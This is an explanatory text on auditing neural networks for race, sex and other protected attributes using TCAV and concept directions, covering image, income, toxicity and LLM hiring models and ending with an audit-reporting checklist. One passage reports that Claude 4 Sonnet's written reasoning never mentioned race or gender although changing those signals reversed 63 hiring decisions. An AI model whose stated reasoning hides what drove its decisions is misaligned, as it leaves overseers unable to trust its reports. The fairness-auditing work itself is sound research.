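*ICON decomposition* compares the results of TCAV and other methods with the effects of interventions in artificial data. The team wrote rules that linked 100 concepts to simple images and an outcome, and trained 90 networks to predict the outcome. Only 15 of the concepts influenced the images. Changing the other 85 could not affect a network's activations, but 60 were correlated with concepts that could. For each of the 15, the team measured how much of the variation in each layer came from changing that concept.

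They rescaled each method's results to add up to 1 and measured their distance from the true values, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is complete disagreement. Their method, which analyses all the concepts and the outcome together, had average distances of 0.34 and 0.22 in the last two layers before the output. The lowest average distances among the seven alternatives were 0.52 and 0.39. Two of the alternatives were versions of TCAV, one using a classifier's direction and the other using the difference of means, and neither was the best alternative in either layer.

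This result is weak evidence about whether TCAV measures sensitivity correctly. The true values describe a concept's effect on a layer, while TCAV measures how the output responds to a step in that layer. A concept can change a layer greatly without affecting the output. The team also points out that TCAV scores are not shares of variance, so part of the distance comes from the difference in scale.

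Their experiment with skin images is closer to an audit. They trained a network on pictures without microscope lenses, then inserted a lens into some of the test pictures, mostly or only those of melanomas. The network could not have learned to treat the lens as a sign of melanoma, but both versions of TCAV gave the lens substantial importance. The team's own method gave it less than 1% in the last two layers.

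The choice of examples could be a simple explanation. The pictures with a lens showed melanomas, while most of the pictures without one showed other conditions. A direction from the pictures without a lens to those with one therefore points towards melanoma as well as towards the lens, and the melanoma output would rise along it even if the lens had no effect. The layers may also have contributed, because TCAV scores become more extreme in layers close to the output.

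A network can respond to something it never saw in training, so the lens's true effect may not be exactly zero. This effect could be measured by inserting the lens into a set of pictures and comparing the melanoma output before and after. The edited pictures could also serve as concept examples for a new direction, with the originals as matched negatives. Any melanomas would cancel out because they appear in both sets.

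For some concepts, no one can make such pairs. The team also studied a network that estimates people's age from brain scans, and no edit to a scan would change only the person's employment status. A linear probe ranked employment status above every other concept except age. The team tested whether the network's estimates depended on employment status among people with the same age and the same values for seven other concepts, and found no significant dependence. This kind of test is weaker than an intervention because it can account only for recorded concepts.

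## Auditing a model for a protected attribute

### Race and gender in two image classifiers

Kim and colleagues included race and gender among the concepts in their first study of TCAV. Although GoogLeNet and Inception V3 have no classes for either attribute, TCAV gave "female" a high score for the class "apron" and linked one racial group to "ping-pong ball". Stock and Cisse had already reported the ping-pong link in 2017, but only qualitatively. For GoogLeNet, Kim and colleagues compared four groups, which they labelled Latino, East Asian, African and Caucasian.

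These scores depend on which pictures each group was compared with. If the team built the race directions in the same way as its texture directions, it contrasted each group's pictures with those of the other three groups combined. Both sets then show people, so the direction does not simply separate people from other things. For an audit, this is a better design than using random photographs as negative examples.

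Relative scores also produce a ranking whether or not the differences matter. Suppose every photograph of a ping-pong ball had sensitivities of 0.003, −0.001, −0.001 and −0.001. The TCAV scores would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, the same as if the sensitivities were a thousand times larger. A t-test would not rule out this result if the signs stayed the same from draw to draw.

The ping-pong result therefore supports only the claim that the logit rises more consistently towards one group's pictures than towards the other groups'. It gives no effect size, and it does not separate race from other differences between the sets of pictures, such as clothing or sports halls. It also does not show that the network harms anyone, because the network classifies balls and makes no decisions about people. To find a harm, an auditor could check whether the network predicts a ping-pong ball more often for one group's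 pictures when there is no ball in them.

The meaning of the apron score likewise depends on whether the rivals were all men or included pictures without people.

To see quickly what else a direction represents, Kim and colleagues sort other pictures by their similarity to it. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a direction for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties. When they sorted striped pictures by a direction for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear suits and ties. An auditor can sort pictures without people by a direction labelled "female", and if kitchens rank highest, the direction also represents kitchens.

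### "Female" and "male" in an income predictor

Wenkmann and Garreau trained a small network on UCI Adult, a standard dataset of census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They wanted to measure stability, so they report how much the scores for "female" and "male" vary with the random negatives and draw no conclusion about sex. The table gives the standard deviation of the TCAV score between draws, calculated from the curves they fitted.

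| Layer, method and concept | 10 negatives | 300 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer, SVM, "female" | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Input layer, SVM, "male" | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| First hidden layer, SVM, "female" | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| First hidden layer, SVM, "male" | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Input layer, difference of means | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| First hidden layer, difference of means | 0.43 | 0.08 |

The largest possible standard deviation is 0.5, reached when half the draws score 0 and half score 1. With ten negatives, the first hidden layer came close to this limit, so most single runs on that layer must have scored near 0 or near 1. Two auditors who each made one run could have published opposite findings about the same network. Even with 300 negatives, the gap between 0.7 and 0.5 in Wenkmann and Garreau's example would be within the usual variation between draws for an SVM.

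A likely reason is the size of the network. Few computations separate its layers from the output, so the sensitivities of many rows may change sign together. Averaging solves this at a price that depends on the method. In the first hidden layer with 300 negatives, the SVM needs about 146 independent runs to bring the standard error for "female" down to 0.02, while the difference of means needs about 16. (The team averaged the variances for the difference of means geometrically, which makes them look somewhat smaller.)

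The SVM scores for "male" varied more than those for "female". About two thirds of the people in UCI Adult are men, so a random sample differs less from the men than from the women.

Even a stable score for "female" would not isolate sex, because the women and men in the data also differ in weekly hours and occupation.

### Identity terms in a toxicity classifier

An auditor can also probe for a legitimate concept and check whether the model responds to it the same way for every group. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır et al., 2022) does this with a classifier that flags toxic comments. It defines a classifier as unfair if it ignores or overuses a feature for some groups compared with others. The feature tested is sentiment, which is relevant to toxicity but does not determine it. "Muslims are grieving" is negative without being abusive, while "You are so smart for a woman"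 is an insult despite containing a positive word.

The classifier was based on the language model RoBERTa and trained on more than 1.8 million public comments. Its developer had also trained it to work equally well on comments that mention different identity groups. Nejadgholi and colleagues put 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment into the sentence "They are …", then fitted 100 directions per level and scored each on 1,000 random tweets. Very negative adjectives averaged 0.87 for the label "toxicity" and 0.92 for "insult". Moderately negative adjectives averaged 0.47 for "toxicity" (standard deviation 0.26) and 0.77 for "insult" (standard deviation 0.14). Neutral and positive adjectives scored 0 for every label.

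The team then replaced "They" with identity terms. For some labels, the classifier now responded to neutral adjectives and sometimes even to positive ones. The developer's training for equal performance had not prevented this. The team concludes that good outcome measures do not guarantee a fair process.

Each of these directions is the average activation of 50 concept sentences, without any negatives, so it includes whatever short texts have in common. This affected a control concept made of random tweets, which scored 0 for every label but would have averaged about 0.5 if random tweets had also been used as negatives. The shared part apparently lowers the logits, so an adjective has to outweigh it before its score can rise above 0. A score of 0 therefore does not show that positive adjectives have no effect.

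A better direction for an identity term would be the average activation of sentences containing the term minus the average activation of the same sentences with "They are …" instead. The subtraction would cancel the adjectives and the sentence pattern, leaving the contribution of the term.

### Race and gender directions in hiring models

More recent audits examine language models that screen job applicants. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names on 111 real résumés for information technology jobs to signal a Black or White, male or female candidate. They told each model not to discriminate and asked it to decide whether to interview the candidate.

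With short prompts, four open models selected Black and White candidates for interviews at rates that differed by less than two percentage points. The gaps grew when the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture to the prompt. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6–9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

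The models' written reasoning did not reveal the influence of demographic signals. In 63 cases, changing the demographic signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

To find out whether the gaps ran through an internal representation, Karvonen and Marks fitted directions for race and gender on a separate set of synthetic decision scenarios. Each direction is the difference between two groups' average activations, with every coordinate divided by its standard deviation. The rival group thus serves as the negatives. At every layer, they then moved each activation *a* to a neutral point along the direction *u*, which has length one:

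*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Here *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along *u*. The edit gives all activations the same value along *u* without setting that value to zero. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1 point. In settings that had shown no gap, the acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit probably did not simply disrupt the models. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1–3.7 points.

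The same study shows why deleting names is not enough. The researchers anonymised the résumés and added membership of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions. A college can also signal prestige or region, but intervening on the race direction, which the researchers had fitted on other material, removed most of the gap.

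Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, probed for competence instead of the protected attribute. To get a competence direction, they took the average activation of sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They then checked whether three small language models placed people from different groups at different points along this direction. Adding the direction to the activations raised the hiring rate in Gemma-2-2B from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. Fuentes and Mueller report that hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups but positions along the competence direction did. They conclude that tests of behaviour can miss hidden bias.

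The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. In a separate test with professional questions, the paper's text describes differences in the internal scores between racial groups, but the caption for the same results reports no significant differences by gender or race. In Llama-3-8B, subtracting the direction cut the hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%, yet without this change, the candidates the model rejected often had higher competence scores than those it accepted. A direction can therefore change a model's decisions when researchers add or subtract it, even if it does not explain the decisions the model normally makes. The equal hiring rates are also inconclusive, because Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only after making the prompts more realistic.

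In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) measured outcomes on a much larger scale, with 29 models and 177 occupations. They generated candidate profiles with known qualifications and stated demographic attributes. Some of the models had instruction tuning, which is further training that adapts a language model to human preferences. These models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. In ten models that the team could compare before and after this training, the advantages grew about fivefold and the disability penalty more than doubled.

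Averages like these can hide effects that differ between candidates. Instruction-tuned models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same general skills, but penalised them more when a profile lacked work experience.

Wang and colleagues also measured how instruction tuning changed each attribute's contribution to the decision inside Olmo-3-32B. At the last layer, the contribution shifted by +0.267 for women, +0.440 for Black candidates and −0.083 for disabled candidates. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was +0.049. An auditor with only this average would have expected the training to help disabled candidates, but their penalty grew across the ten pairs of models. The internal shift was also larger for race than for gender, although gender had the larger effect on hiring. The hiring figures pool many models and the internal ones come from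 one, so the two need not agree exactly, but the comparison shows that an internal measure is a poor substitute for counting who is hired.

### An audit of the income model

The income predictor is convenient for a full audit because sex is a single column in the data. The auditor starts by writing down the claim, such as "The network gives women a lower probability of earning over $50,000 than men with the same education, age, occupation and hours." The auditor should also state how large a difference would matter, for example two percentage points.

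*Fairness in Deep Learning* (2019), a survey, divides the rest of the work into finding out whether the network has captured the attribute and measuring how much it contributes to the prediction. The auditor can cover both with three directions, all fitted as differences of means:

- women against random rows
- men against random rows
- women against matched men

Everyone in the data is either a woman or a man, so the directions found for women and for men, each using random rows as negative examples, should be opposite. If they are not, the samples are too small or the concept examples are not typical of their group.

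For the matched direction, the auditor copies each woman's row and changes the sex to male. Searching for real men who match on every other column would give the same result, since the columns are the network's only input. Some columns have values that depend on sex, such as the UCI Adult column for a person's relationship to others in the household, which includes "wife" and "husband". Leaving "wife" in place creates an impossible record, but changing it to "husband" means testing two columns at once. The auditor can run both versions and report them separately.

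The auditor should check the length of the matched direction before scaling it to length one. If the network ignores the sex column, the two activations in each pair are identical and the direction has length zero. If the network nearly ignores the column, scaling gives that tiny difference the same length as a large one.

The auditor then scores each direction in several layers, drawing new random negatives for every run. The matched direction uses no random negatives, so the auditor should draw a new sample of women for each of its runs. If the network has a logit for each of the two outcomes, the auditor should use the difference between them, because this difference determines the probability.

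The usual TCAV score covers only rows labelled with the class, here people who earn over $50,000, most of whom are men. Scoring all rows, separately for women and men, better shows how the network responds to the population it will be used on. In each layer, the auditor also scores control directions between random sets of rows.

In the next test, the auditor changes the sex in every input row, runs the network again, and records the change in probability. The average change matters, as do the shares of people whose probability rises and falls and the number whose prediction crosses the threshold.

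Finally, the auditor measures outcomes by group, without changing any rows. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 women and 300 out of 1,000 men in the test data earn over $50,000, and the network correctly identifies 50 of these women and 240 of these men. It misses 50% of the high-earning women and 20% of the high-earning men. With only 100 high-earning women, the 50% figure has a standard error of five percentage points, so the auditor should also publish the counts. Equality of opportunity, a common criterion, requires the network to miss the same share of high earners in both groups. A stricter criterion, equalised odds, also requires it to wrongly label the same share of lower earners as high earners in both groups.

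A probe could not have revealed this gap, because the gap may exist even if changing the sex has no effect on any prediction. The network may work better for careers that are more common among men. A network that adds a bonus for women would be highly sensitive to sex, but it could still miss 20% of high earners among both men and women. Whether the bonus is acceptable is a legal and moral question that can't be answered from the TCAV score or the error rates.

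### What each pattern of results supports

In the table, "differs" means that the scores for a direction are clearly different from those of the control directions.

| Women against random rows | Women against matched men | Changing the sex in the input | Supported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs | Differs | Changes the output, same sign | The network responds to the sex column. |
| Differs | Does not differ | No change | The output follows something else that differs between women and men, such as hours. |
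| Does not differ | Differs | Changes the output, same sign | The network responds to the sex column, but other differences between the groups cancel the effect in the unmatched direction. |
| Either | Differs | No change | The effect is too small to matter, or there is an error in the matching or the direction. |
| Does not differ | Does not differ | Changes the output | The probe missed a response to sex. |
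| Does not differ | Does not differ | No change | The tests found no response to the sex column. Proxies remain possible. |

Each of these patterns can occur with or without a gap in error rates. When probing and changing the input give different results, changing the input provides better evidence for this network because it tests the claim directly. The probe can still help locate the layer where a response arises. It matters more for photographs or voice recordings, where no one can change a person's sex without also changing other features.

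Pfau and colleagues argue that concept-based measures may suit fairness research better than correlations between an attribute and a model's predictions, because correlation is a limited guide to causal effect. This argument holds only if the concept direction represents the attribute alone. If the attribute is correlated with other features in the examples used to fit the direction, the direction may represent those features too, and the measure would then reflect that correlation.

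### High scores that are not about the attribute

Photographs chosen to represent a sex or a race also show other things. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) points out that pictures chosen for "man" may also contain white shirts, office backgrounds or a particular ethnicity. If the concept "man" scores high for the class "doctor", any of these could be the reason. *Fairness in Deep Learning* suggests defining a racial group by a set of pictures of people with darker skin, which has the same problem. The resulting direction may partly represent skin tone or lighting, and a network that responds to dark pictures would then appear to respond to race.

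*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* treats "doctor" as biased towards men if the score for "men" greatly exceeds the score for "women". This comparison can miss a bias, because both scores can be 1 even if a step towards "men" raises the "doctor" logit far more than a step towards "women" does. Training a single probe with men as the positive examples and women as the negative examples avoids this problem.

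In tabular data, occupation and hours can cause the same problem. Suppose a layer has one unit for sex (1 for women, 0 for men) and another for weekly hours in tens, and women work 36 hours on average and men 42. The direction for women, with men as the negative examples, is (1, −0.6). If the output depends only on hours, with a gradient of (0, 0.5), every row has a sensitivity of −0.3 and the TCAV score is 0. An auditor might conclude that the network penalizes women, although its output does not depend on the sex unit.

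Matching on hours changes the direction to (1, 0) and the sensitivity to zero, but the TCAV score is still 0. Only separate counts of negative and zero sensitivities distinguish the two tests.

### Low scores that do not clear the model

If a developer deletes the sex column, an auditor can no longer test the network by changing that column. The network can still infer sex from "wife" and "husband", or from occupations in which nearly everyone is of the same sex. If the negative examples were men who matched the women on these columns, the concept direction would leave out these proxies and the audit would find no response. The auditor should therefore also fit a direction using men who match the women only on legitimate qualifications, and compare the error rates for women and men.

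A score near 0.5 can also hide opposite responses to sex in different groups. If being a woman raises the output for part-time workers and lowers it for full-time workers, scoring the two groups separately would show this.

In other cases, the derivative itself is zero. Let *s* be 0 for men and 1 for women, and suppose the network adds −2 × max(0, *s* − 0.5) to the logit. For a man, a small increase in *s* doesn't change the logit because *s* stays below 0.5, but changing *s* from 0 to 1 lowers it by 1. If the auditor scores only high earners and most of them are men, most of the sensitivities are zero.

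The concept examples can cause a low score too. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that concepts defined with medical images from the majority population may give less meaningful directions for minority patients, whose bodies may differ from the examples. If an auditor fits a direction for a sign of disease mostly on pictures of light skin, a low score on pictures of dark skin could mean either that the network does not use the sign in these patients or that the direction does not represent it in them. The auditor can distinguish the two by measuring the direction's accuracy separately for each group.

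A clean result also applies only to the conditions tested. The hiring models that treated candidates almost equally with short prompts stopped doing so when Karvonen and Marks added a company description. An audit should use inputs like those the model will receive in use.

### What an audit report must disclose

As Schnoor and colleagues have shown, TCAV results are open to manipulation: someone can choose or alter the example sets to shift the result, so the auditor should choose them independently of the model's developer and publish them. Readers need the following information to judge the finding:

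- the claim in one sentence, and the size of the difference that would matter
- the version of the model, the output measured, and any threshold for decisions
- the source and number of concept examples, and who assigned people to groups
- every negative set the auditor tried, with its source, size and selection method, the features it matches, and the share of negatives that show the attribute
- all the layers tested, including those without a significant result
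- the fitting method and its settings, the length of each direction before scaling, and its accuracy for each group
- the number of runs, the number of negatives per run and the size of the pool
- the average score and its standard deviation, with the shares of positive, negative and zero sensitivities
- the scores of the control directions, and the total number of significance tests
- what the auditor changed in the inputs and what stayed the same, the average effect, and the number of decisions that changed
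- selection rates and error rates for each group, with the number of people behind each figure
- the proxies the auditor looked for, and the groups too small to test
- the example sets themselves or, if privacy rules out publishing them, how an independent reviewer can inspect them
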